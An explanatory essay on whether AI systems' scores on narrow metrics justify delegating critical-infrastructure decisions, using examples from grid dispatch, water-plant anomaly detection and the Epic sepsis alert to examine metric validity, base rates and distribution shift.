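# Handing infrastructure decisions to AI on the strength of narrow metrics

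## The decisions at stake and the argument for handing them over

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure endangers life or essential services. Official lists are longer. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's 2022 directive on the subject, which names eleven sectors, including banking, space and food production.

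Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve at a wastewater plant. The term excludes office IT, such as the plant's billing software. A fault in the controller can injure someone, which is why *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance issued in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, uses "safety" to mean physical safety only.

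Operators of these systems can now buy or build AI that beats people, or older software, on a test score. The score then becomes the reason for letting the AI decide. Such a score is a narrow metric, a number that measures one limited aspect of performance on a fixed test or in a fixed record of operation. Delegation means letting the AI decide, and it ranges from giving advice that people usually follow to acting without anyone's approval. Whether the score justifies delegation depends on several assumptions that people seldom write down.

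### What AI systems decide or advise on

Forecasting is a well-established use of AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, and it must predict how much power customers will use and how much the generators and batteries can supply. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of very large customers whose consumption is flexible. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each forecast averages the output of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to analyse what is happening in the market, and the tools do not switch anything on or off.

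ERCOT is also developing a tool to find wrong prices in its real-time market. Hand-written rules now do this slowly and with errors, and some faults could go unnoticed for more than six months. For the longer term, ERCOT lists fault detection and faster calculations for dispatch, the decision about which generators run and at what output. The current calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many situations it studies in real time.

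Other systems advise the control room directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool that a transmission operator put into its control room. GridOptions gives the operator several possible actions with the evidence for and against each, whereas most tools offer a single recommendation to accept or reject. Argonne National Laboratory has tested the accuracy, speed and reliability of GridMind, an assistant that runs on large language models, and presents it as a co-pilot that does not replace operators. Outside the power sector, hospitals run software that scans patient records and alerts staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. Driverless taxis give software the most control, since it does all the driving.

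### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers graded automation long before the current AI systems. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this grading to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for driving automation. Four levels are enough to follow the argument about infrastructure, and one task in a grid control room illustrates them all.

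Swissgrid runs the Swiss transmission grid, where generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the frequency from drifting away from 50 hertz. When a bad weather forecast or a power-plant change upsets the schedule, Swissgrid calls on control energy by paying suppliers to raise or lower their output at short notice. Someone has to decide how much control energy to call on, when, and from which market. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the control room first uses a reserve that it activates manually and keeps a second, automatic reserve for critical situations.

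Suppose that cloud is about to cut solar output and the forecast shows a shortage of 200 megawatts in half an hour.

| Degree of delegation | What the system does about the shortage | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Displays the expected shortage and the cheapest offers | No order goes out |
| Action after approval | Prepares the order and waits for confirmation | No order goes out |
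| Action with a human veto | Announces the order and sends it after a set delay unless the operator cancels | The order goes out |
| Action alone within limits | Sends the order at once, provided it stays under a ceiling on volume and price | The order has already gone out |

The right-hand column matters most, because a distracted operator blocks an action that needs approval but lets through one that can only be vetoed. Sharma and Pursiainen's main distinction is also between a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision, and a human "on the loop", who can interrupt. They want approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake can do great harm, and accept supervision with an override for steady-state operation. For crises, they add an arrangement in which people set the goals and limits and the AI works only within them.

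Swissgrid's own system has moved along this scale, as Steiner describes for the company in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The Optimizer began as a decision-support tool. Control room staff were sceptical because they had been activating control energy for decades. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time, and the company brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team turned it into an autopilot that selects and activates control energy without approval. Operators keep an overview and regularly check and categorise the results. The Optimizer now operates at the fourth degree of the scale for one of the many tasks a control room handles.

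A system whose formal role is to advise can have more authority than that label suggests. Swissgrid says its specialists have hardly any time for manual analysis on a busy day. An operator with so little time will probably follow the system's recommendation, which comes close to letting the system make the decision.

### How the scores work

Developers usually score forecasts by their average error, which is the average hourly gap between the forecast and what happened, regardless of whether the forecast was too high or too low. Misses of 50, 100 and 150 megawatts give an average error of 100 megawatts. Some developers square each gap before averaging and then take the square root of the average, so that big misses count for more. With this method, the same three misses give an error of about 108 megawatts.

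Detectors need a different kind of score because they can go wrong in two ways: they can raise a false alarm or miss a real event. Suppose a detector watches a power line for 1,000 hours, 20 of which contain a fault. It raises 25 alarms, and 15 of them are right. So 60% of its alarms are correct (its precision), and it finds 75% of the faults (its recall, called sensitivity in medicine). Most detectors can trade precision against recall. They rate how suspicious the data looks and raise an alarm when the rating passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

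The F1 score combines the two shares in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the detector above, this is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The score drops sharply if either share is low, so a detector cannot do well by sounding an alarm every hour. One false alarm lowers the score as much as one missed fault. The calculation leaves out the 970 fault-free hours in which the detector raised no alarm.

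Systems that operate continuously can also be measured by their rate of bad events. For vehicles, this is usually events per mile. Six injury crashes over 12 million miles, for example, is a rate of 0.5 per million miles, which analysts can compare with the rate for human drivers. Whoever computes the rate has to decide what counts as an event, since crashes range from scraped bumpers to fatal collisions. Grid operators track similar rates, such as outages per customer per year.

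### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose an AI system has beaten the human operators, or their current software, on one of these scores. The argument from that result to transferring authority to the system requires seven premises.

1. The metric measures what matters. If the score is forecast error, a lower error really does mean a more secure supply.
2. The score holds in service. The equipment, weather and customers that the system meets at work are enough like those in the test.
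3. The average settles the rare cases. A system that does better over thousands of ordinary hours will also do well enough in the ice storm.
4. The comparison with people is fair. Both sides faced the same task under the same conditions, and the evaluators counted their errors in the same way.
5. The score stays meaningful once rewarded. When contracts and bonuses depend on the number, nobody finds a way to raise it without improving the service.
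6. Human supervision catches the rest. Whatever the system gets wrong, an operator notices in time and corrects it.
7. Responsibility can follow the task. When the machine decides badly, some person or organisation still answers for the result.

Therefore the system should decide.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the operators described above claim less. ERCOT starts from the need for speed and accuracy in real-time operation and concludes that machine learning should give its operators recommendations, which is well short of the fourth degree. Swissgrid does hand over the action, but its published case rests on cost, workload and the limits of human analysis, not on a test score. Writing out all seven premises is still useful, because anyone who accepts the conclusion on the strength of a score has relied on each of them to some extent, even if nobody mentioned it.

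The importance of getting the metric right depends on how much is delegated. If operators weigh the system's advice and have time to reject it, an error in the metric may do little harm. If the system acts alone, supervision mostly means checking afterwards, so the metric, the test conditions and the treatment of rare cases have to be right in advance. The premises also support one another. A defender can concede that the test was imperfect and still reach the conclusion, provided that human supervision is good enough to compensate. But supervision doesn't support the last premise, about accountability, because a machine could outperform every operator and it could still be unclear who must answer for its failures.

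*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents for power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. It treats safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security as properties that a developer must demonstrate separately, however well the agent performs its task. Someone who accepts the seven premises would reply that a good enough score already provides much of the evidence for these properties.

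### The case for automation

The argument has force because machines don't get tired or bored on a night shift, and people make mistakes that nobody would tolerate in a product. Sharma and Pursiainen, who oppose full autonomy in crises, concede that the stress and information overload of a crisis make people misjudge more often, narrow their attention and leave them less able to cope with complexity. On ordinary days the problem is volume. Swissgrid says that balancing the grid in real time involves more than a person can analyse, so nobody can guarantee the cheapest choice every time.

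Some actions must happen faster than a person can approve them. A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a line and, when the reading indicates a fault, trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Relays have acted alone for generations, because waiting for a person to confirm each trip would let faults damage equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen extend this reasoning to AI that balances load within milliseconds or stops an electrical failure from spreading, provided that its design assures safety. However, a relay follows a rule that an engineer can write out and test in advance, while a model that has learned from data may contain no such rule. Relays show that acting without human approval is not in itself reckless, but they don't show how much evidence should be required before a learned system does so.

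Delay can also waste money and harm patients. Bult and Zumwald, the chairman and chief executive of Swissgrid, say in *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, their letter in the company's report for 2025, that the autopilot has already saved tens of millions of francs. Swissinfo put the saving in control-energy costs at €20 million. The savings are the company's own claim, but customers ultimately pay for balancing the grid, and a saving of that size is hard to dismiss. In a hospital, delay can affect lives. If an alert system finds deteriorating patients hours sooner, some patients get help too late during each further month of trials. Keeping the old arrangement is also a decision, and the people it harms are harder to count. A narrow metric can also understate a machine's value. Forecast error, for example, doesn't measure the hours of operators' time that an automatic forecast frees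 for other work.

Critics often object that nobody can explain how a learned model reaches its output. ERCOT cites this as part of the reason its own adoption has been slow. Defenders reply that human judgement is opaque too. An experienced dispatcher who "felt" that a line was about to overload cannot fully account for the feeling, and the explanation she gives afterwards may not be accurate. If she may decide without fully explaining how, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

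*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, rejects the reply that human judgement is opaque too. It argues that institutions rarely leave high-stakes decisions to one person's unaided judgement. Because people are inscrutable and make mistakes, institutions surround them with rules, assigned roles, a duty to give reasons and a way to challenge the result. The chapter takes this point from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who holds that reason-giving never depended on people being able to describe their own thought processes accurately. Since the safeguards exist because human judgement is opaque, that opacity doesn't justify exempting machines from them.

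The chapter is about decisions such as hiring and credit, where the person affected can ask for reasons. People don't appeal when a circuit breaker trips, but a control room has similar safeguards, such as written procedures, shift logs, training requirements, and an investigation after a serious failure. The dispatcher with the feeling works under these safeguards. A defender of automation can accept this and still want the machine to decide, as long as the operator can say which procedure the machine must follow, what record it leaves, and who can overrule it.

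## Whether the metric measures what matters

The argument for delegation rests on the premise that a better score means a better service. Whether it does depends on the metric's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing. Psychologists cannot observe a personality directly and compare it with questionnaire results, so they needed other ways to show that their questionnaires measured anything. Operators have the same problem because they cannot directly observe the security of a grid or the safety of a hospital ward.

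A system can be accurate on a test that has poor construct validity. Accuracy only means that the system's answers match the answer key, and the key may cover the wrong thing or only part of the right one. For instance, a dispatch tool scored on cost can get an excellent score while its cheap schedules break the network's limits.

Benchmark developers often don't establish this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of model behind control-room assistants such as GridMind. The benchmarks came from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks set the models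 a complete real-world task.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. GSM8K's makers also present it as a test of reasoning, which is a much larger claim. An operator who reads that one assistant "reasons" better than another should ask whether the test included anything like a switching plan.

The review's percentages are rough because its sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The evidence of a validity problem is much more precise for water plants.

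### Detecting attacks on a water plant

An intruder who takes over a plant's control system will usually disturb some of its sensor readings. A detector learns what the readings look like in normal operation and raises an alarm when they differ. Researchers compare such detectors on public recordings from two test beds, SWaT and WADI. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (Naito, Taguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes both. SWaT is a scaled-down version of an industrial plant that produces filtered water. Its recording covers 11 days, with 41 attacks over four of them. WADI extends SWaT with a water distribution system, and its recording covers 16 days, with 15 attacks over two of them.

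The usual score is F1, but most studies first apply point adjustment, a step Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the detector flags even one reading during an attack, the evaluator counts every reading in that attack as correctly flagged. Each flagged reading outside an attack still counts as one error.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings and contains two attacks of 500 readings each. A useless detector flags 50 readings at random. Attacks make up a tenth of the recording, so about 5 flags will land in them, and there is roughly an 85% chance that both attacks contain at least one flag.

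Without point adjustment, 5 of the 50 flags are right, which is a precision of 0.10. The detector finds 5 of the 1,000 attack readings, which is a recall of 0.005. Its F1 score is about 0.01.

With point adjustment, the evaluator credits the detector with all 1,000 attack readings, and only the 45 stray flags count against it. Precision rises to about 0.96 (1,000 ÷ 1,045), recall is 1, and the F1 score is about 0.98.

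This happens because the attacks are long. A 500-reading attack is easy to hit with random flags, and a single flag inside it counts as 500 correct answers, while a flag outside any attack counts as only one error.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, tried the same thing on real recordings. Their detector gave every reading a random number between 0 and 1 and flagged the highest. On WADI, it flagged only 0.17% of the readings (roughly 300 of 172,801) and reached an adjusted F1 of 0.96, marginally better than the best real detector in their comparison.

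| Score | WADI, random | WADI, best real detector | SWaT, random | SWaT, best real detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Composite F1 (explained below) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The "best" detector is the one that did best overall across the seven data sets that Garg and colleagues used. The random detector also beat it on a third water data set, from a circulation rig, but lost to it on the data from a sugar factory, spacecraft and computer servers. All the scores in the table use the alarm threshold that was best in hindsight. A plant could not know that threshold in advance, so even the real detectors' figures are upper limits.

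Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by mathematical argument and by experiment. They showed that a random score could easily match the best published methods, whose high F1 scores had given the impression that detectors were clearly improving. An adjusted score of 0.96 on WADI was therefore no evidence that a detector had any skill. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still lists point adjustment among widely used metrics, and again finds that random predictions can score relatively high on it.

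### What an operator needs from an alarm

Point adjustment had a sensible purpose. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that an alert at any moment of an attack might be enough for staff to react in time. Control room staff don't need hundreds of alarms about the same attack.

Plain F1 is poorly suited to this. In the recording with 10,000 readings, a detector that raised exactly one alarm in each attack and none elsewhere would have perfect precision. But it would flag only 2 of the 1,000 attack readings, so its F1 score would be 0.004. That is less than half the random detector's score, so an operator who relied on plain F1 would reject the better detector.

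Garg and colleagues proposed a composite F1 that counts precision by readings and recall by attacks. The one-alarm detector gets a perfect 1 on this score, and the random detector gets about 0.18. The score also restores the expected order on the water data, with the real detector far ahead of the random one. But 0.53 on WADI is far below 0.96, and a plant manager might feel very differently about the two numbers.

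The composite score still doesn't reflect when the alarm comes. An alarm in the last second of an attack counts as much as one in the first, and attacks on WADI lasted up to 29 minutes. The score also doesn't measure whether the alarm helps staff find the fault. Garg and colleagues tested that separately by giving each method the times of the attacks and having it rank the sensors and actuators involved. The best overall method placed a true cause among its top three in 54% of WADI's attacks and 63% of SWaT's. The task is difficult partly because an attack on one component can disturb others downstream.

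Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) list nine such requirements in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. For example, an earlier alarm should score higher than a later one, and repeated alarms about one event should lower the score. They checked 37 existing metrics, and none met all nine requirements. They also offer a new metric that does, though they wrote the requirements themselves. They assume that staff must investigate every alarm, so every extra alarm adds work. That seems right for a control room, but less so for software that only logs events for a weekly review.

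Scores also depend on how the evaluators prepare the data. When Naito and colleagues tested a detector developed at Toshiba, they left out two SWaT sensors and one WADI sensor. Their readings moved far outside the training range whether or not an attack was under way, and keeping them would have distorted the evaluation. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a plant with such a sensor would still get the false alarms it causes.

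Researchers have proposed many replacements for point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested eleven metrics with detectors that had no skill. A metric failed on a recording if a random detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. With one random run per recording, no metric failed on more than 11% of the 250 recordings in the main archive, which is an improvement on point adjustment.

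The results changed when Lyu made many random runs and kept only the best. Affiliation-F1, which credits alarms near an event as well as inside it, failed on a quarter of the recordings with the best of three runs and on 98% with the best of 41. Most metrics based on precision and recall failed far less often, on 14% of the recordings or fewer, although several failed on about a quarter or more in one of the other data sets. Picking the best of many runs is a mild way of gaming a metric, and a buyer can guard against it by asking how many runs the developer made. The study is a single-author preprint that did not include SWaT or WADI, so its failure rates may not apply to water plants.

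Kim and colleagues proposed one of the sturdier replacements, which credits a whole attack only if the detector flagged at least a set share of the readings taken during it. With the share set at 20%, the random flags in the earlier example earn no extra credit, and their score stays at 0.01. The detector that raises one well-placed alarm per attack earns no extra credit either, and its score stays at 0.004. Because the rule denies extra credit to the behaviour that point adjustment was supposed to reward as well as to lucky guesses, a plant that wants one alarm per attack should not choose its detector by this score.

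### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have a similar problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

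Studies of such software usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the software gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

The first version did poorly in several outside tests. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) survey earlier studies in which its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the software, at standard thresholds, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

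One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so software that relies on the order can score well by "predicting" what the staff have noticed, but its alert comes too late to be useful. An evaluation that counts such predictions measures agreement with the doctors rather than the warning the hospital wanted.

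Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned copies on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. The outside study found 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the developer's figures. On the same patients, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84.

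Wong and colleagues also checked whether the second version was just flagging patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. They excluded predictions made after the first sign of that suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first sign, depending on the health system. The second version therefore seems to give staff information they did not already have.

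On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the software's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that expects the alert to cover every emergency department patient would need another safeguard for those excluded.

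Even the better version raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The problem looks worse to bedside staff, who can get repeated alerts about the same patient because the software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes.

Tuttle and colleagues used 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area to test how much the evaluation method affects the measured accuracy of sepsis predictions. They first evaluated each stay as a whole, as most clinical studies do, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts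 for each true one.

Scoring whole stays resembles point adjustment, since one high score in the eight hours before onset is enough to count the case as found. The comparison isn't exact, because one high score is also enough to count a patient without sepsis as a false alarm. But ten false alarms about the same patient count as one, even though a nurse has to deal with all ten.

The preprint by Tuttle and colleagues covers one regional system that had not tuned the software. The loss was smaller in the tuned copies that Wong and colleagues tested. The AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, but staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one true case. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

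These figures all measure prediction, but a hospital buys the alert to get patients treated sooner and reduce deaths. The AUROC would be just as high if nobody opened the alerts, so it doesn't measure whether they achieve either aim.

### When the event is rare

The AUROC is a poor guide to false alarms, as the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues show. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, yet only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis. The difference comes from the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases examined. After the exclusions, sepsis occurred in 6.4% of encounters in Oregon but only 1.8% at MetroHealth, so the software at MetroHealth had far more healthy patients to flag by mistake for each patient with sepsis.

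Faults in infrastructure are usually much rarer than that. Suppose a detector examines a pumping station in one-minute windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a fault. The detector finds 99% of the faults (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 99% of the normal windows (its specificity). Over a million windows, the results are as follows:

- 100 windows contain a fault, and the detector finds 99 of them.
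- 999,900 windows are normal, and the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of them, which is 9,999.
- The operator receives 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real.

So about one alarm in a hundred is real, although both of the detector's scores are 99%. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With an event this rare, precision depends almost entirely on specificity. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly change the precision, but raising specificity to 99.99% would make about half the alarms real.

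Accuracy, the share of all windows the detector gets right, is even less informative. This detector is right on 99% of windows, and one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99%. For this reason, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) advises against using accuracy for this kind of task.

A test set can hide the problem if it contains too many events. Attacks make up 5.76% of the readings in the WADI test data. At that rate, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of 86% and an F1 score of 0.92. In the pumping station, where one window in 10,000 contains a fault, the same detector would have an F1 score of 0.02, even though it would be no worse at telling a fault from normal operation. A buyer can correct for this before installing anything by recalculating the scores with the plant's own fault rate.

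A detector with low precision can still be useful. Ten thousand one-minute windows cover about a week, so the pumping station would get roughly 14 false alarms a day. If each takes a minute to check and a missed fault could flood the station, the operator may accept them. But if the same control room watches 50 stations, it gets a false alarm about every two minutes, and the staff will not check them all.

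F1 cannot settle that choice because it gives precision and recall equal weight. Sørbø and Ruocco recommend the more general F-beta score, which lets the evaluator set how much more recall counts. With a beta of 2, for example, recall is treated as twice as important as precision. The operator should choose the weight based on the consequences of a missed fault and of a wasted check, before seeing which product scores highest.

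## Whether a test score holds in service

A metric can measure the right thing and still mislead, because a score measures performance only under the conditions of the test. If a developer tests a demand forecaster on three mild winters, the operator can infer little from the score about a severe one. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, did far better in some outside tests than in others. The argument for delegation depends on conditions in service being close enough to those of the test for the score to hold.

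### How service differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built and tested on and those it meets in service. On a power grid, a heatwave can cause distribution shift by pushing demand above anything in the training data. A utility can also cause it by taking a line out for repair, even if customers behave as before.

Drift is a slower kind of shift. Solar farms and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that limit how much current flows into a fault. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) note in *EvEMTBench*, a benchmark for grid protection, that this makes faults look different from what established protection methods assume. As a region adds solar farms, a detector that worked well in its first year may get worse even if no one changes it.

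A score can also drop in service, even when nothing on the grid has changed, if information from the test data reached the model during training. This is called leakage, and it means the test partly measures memory. It can easily happen by accident. EvEMTBench cuts each simulated event into 50-millisecond windows that start 5 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their data. If developers shuffled the windows and set some aside for testing, the model would already have trained on near-copies of the test windows. Oelhaf and colleagues prevent this by keeping all the windows from one event together, either in training or in testing. A buyer can ask a vendor how it divided its data.

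### Models with equal scores

Even a clean test may not be enough to choose a model. The same training process can produce many models that have practically equal test scores but behave very differently in service. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Which model the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training.

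The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.35 and D = 10. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but under the standard epidemic equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 36% with the second. In their simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

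The researchers found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic markers, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable markers. The models scored about equally on British participants. Their scores varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

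If a training set lacks something that service requires, every model trained on it should fail in much the same way. Underspecification is different because some of the models perform well in service, but the ordinary test doesn't show which ones. An operator choosing between two models with equal scores therefore needs a stress test, which deliberately changes the conditions. The same problem affects updates, since a retrained version may behave differently even if the earlier model has a good record in service.

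### Finding the cheapest safe dispatch

Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest way to meet demand without breaking the network's limits. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. A distant plant charges €20 per megawatt-hour and a local plant €50, but the line from the distant plant can carry only 60 megawatts. The best solution is 60 megawatts from the distant plant and 40 from the local one, at €3,200 an hour. If a model proposes 66 and 34 instead, its solution looks 5.6% cheaper, but only because it overloads the line by 10%.

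Real networks have many more generators and lines, and they also have voltage limits. Operators have to repeat the calculation whenever demand changes, so the appeal of machine learning is speed. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional solver took 14 seconds per case on its largest network, while a trained neural network took 18 milliseconds.

Their benchmark compares 13 methods on standard test networks with 30, 118 and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Some methods learn only from solved examples. Physics-informed methods also build the network's limits or equations into training, for instance by penalising a model that breaks them. Hybrid methods add a separate step that corrects or completes the model's answer. On each network, the methods were trained on 10,000 cases and tested on 1,000 new ones. The benchmark records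 the error in the generators' output, the size of any limit violations, the difference in cost from the solver's solution, and the time taken. It records these for both the full equations (AC) and a simplified version (DC) that treats voltages as fixed and ignores line resistance.

On the 300-bus network in the simplified version, a plain linear model had an average cost gap of only −0.003%. Yet it set some generators outside their permitted range, and in an average case the worst-affected line carried nearly 5% more than its rating. Total cost can hide such errors because shifting output between generators may barely change the bill while sending power down different lines. In the average, cases that come out too cheap also cancel those that come out too expensive. The linear model still ranked first among the simplified-version methods because the ranking gives cost, error and speed as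 much weight as violations, so an operator who chose from the ranking alone would get a dispatch that breaks limits.

Liu, He and colleagues then tested the models on the 118-bus network under changed conditions, without retraining them. In one test, demand varied about twice as much as in training. In the other, the network was heavily loaded and congested. The results below are for the full equations.

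| Method | Error, normal test | Error, wider demand swings | Error, heavy load | Average overload of the worst line, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.3% | 1.5% | 87.1% | 124% |
| Linear model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 100.6% | 338% |
| Neural network trained with penalties | 1.1% | 1.9% | 69.1% | 257% |
| The same network plus a recovery step | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

The plain neural network ranked first among the full-equation methods on the normal test. Under heavy load, its error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%, and the worst line carried more than twice its rating on average. The network's dispatch looked about 26% cheaper than the correct one, for the same reason as in the town example. Penalties during training didn't prevent the failure, because they reflected the limits of the training cases.

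The heavy-load test is harsher than its name suggests because it changes the grid's operating limits as well as the demand. The neural network receives only the demand as input, so it cannot account for the new limits. But operators do change limits, and *Loop-OPF* (2026) states that learned dispatch models in general cannot represent even a small change in the limit of one critical line. The moderate results for wider demand swings are probably a better guide to an ordinary busy week.

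The benchmark has other limits. All its data are simulated, the shifted tests used only the 118-bus network, and no test removed a line. The methods mostly ran with common settings, so careful tuning might improve their results. The benchmark's violation total adds quantities in different units, so it can rank methods but has no direct physical meaning. The AC results also leave out cases in which the follow-up calculation of voltages and flows found no solution, and for one hybrid method on the 300-bus network, the published error covers only 3.3% of the cases.

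### What the correction step does, and what it costs

The recovery step in the last row of the table first checks the model's proposal against the network's current limits. If the proposal fails, a conventional solver calculates the dispatch. On the normal test, every proposal failed the check, so the solver ran every time and the zero error is mostly due to it.

The time savings largely disappear as well. The following are average times per case for the full equations under normal conditions:

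| Method | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 ms | 11 ms | 18 ms |
| Prediction plus recovery | 233 ms | 564 ms | 1,553 ms |
| Conventional solver | 67 ms | 433 ms | 14,093 ms |

Prediction plus recovery was slower than the conventional solver on the two smaller networks. On the largest network, it was about nine times as fast, but the recovery failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

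Correction is much faster in the simplified version, where it only has to find the nearest dispatch within the limits. Under heavy load on the 118-bus network, it removed all the violations in about 7 milliseconds, while a conventional solution took 420 milliseconds under normal conditions. The corrected dispatch cost 3.8% more than the optimum. That extra cost may be worth accepting when time is short, if the simplified equations are accurate enough for the decision.

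In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) tested three learned dispatch methods on a 14-bus network. On the normal test, 99.6% to 100% of the methods' solutions were feasible, meaning they broke no limits. Under heavy load, the figures were 79.2%, 0% and 99.9%. Because the three methods had different designs, this isn't strictly underspecification, but a buyer who saw only the normal scores would have had the same difficulty choosing between them.

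The correction calculates the voltages and flows that a proposed dispatch would cause, measures how far they exceed the limits, and adjusts the dispatch to reduce the excess. It repeats this up to 40 times. With the correction, all three methods reached 100% feasibility in every test, at an average of 64 to 70 milliseconds per case, compared with 220 for the conventional solver. However, the correction ignores cost and is not guaranteed to find a feasible dispatch, and nobody yet knows how well it works on a large network.

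### When the network itself changes

ML-OPF-Bench kept each network's layout fixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) took models trained on a 14-bus network and tested them on 50 versions of that network with altered lines. The models calculated power flow, a simpler problem that involves finding the voltages and line flows once generation and demand are set.

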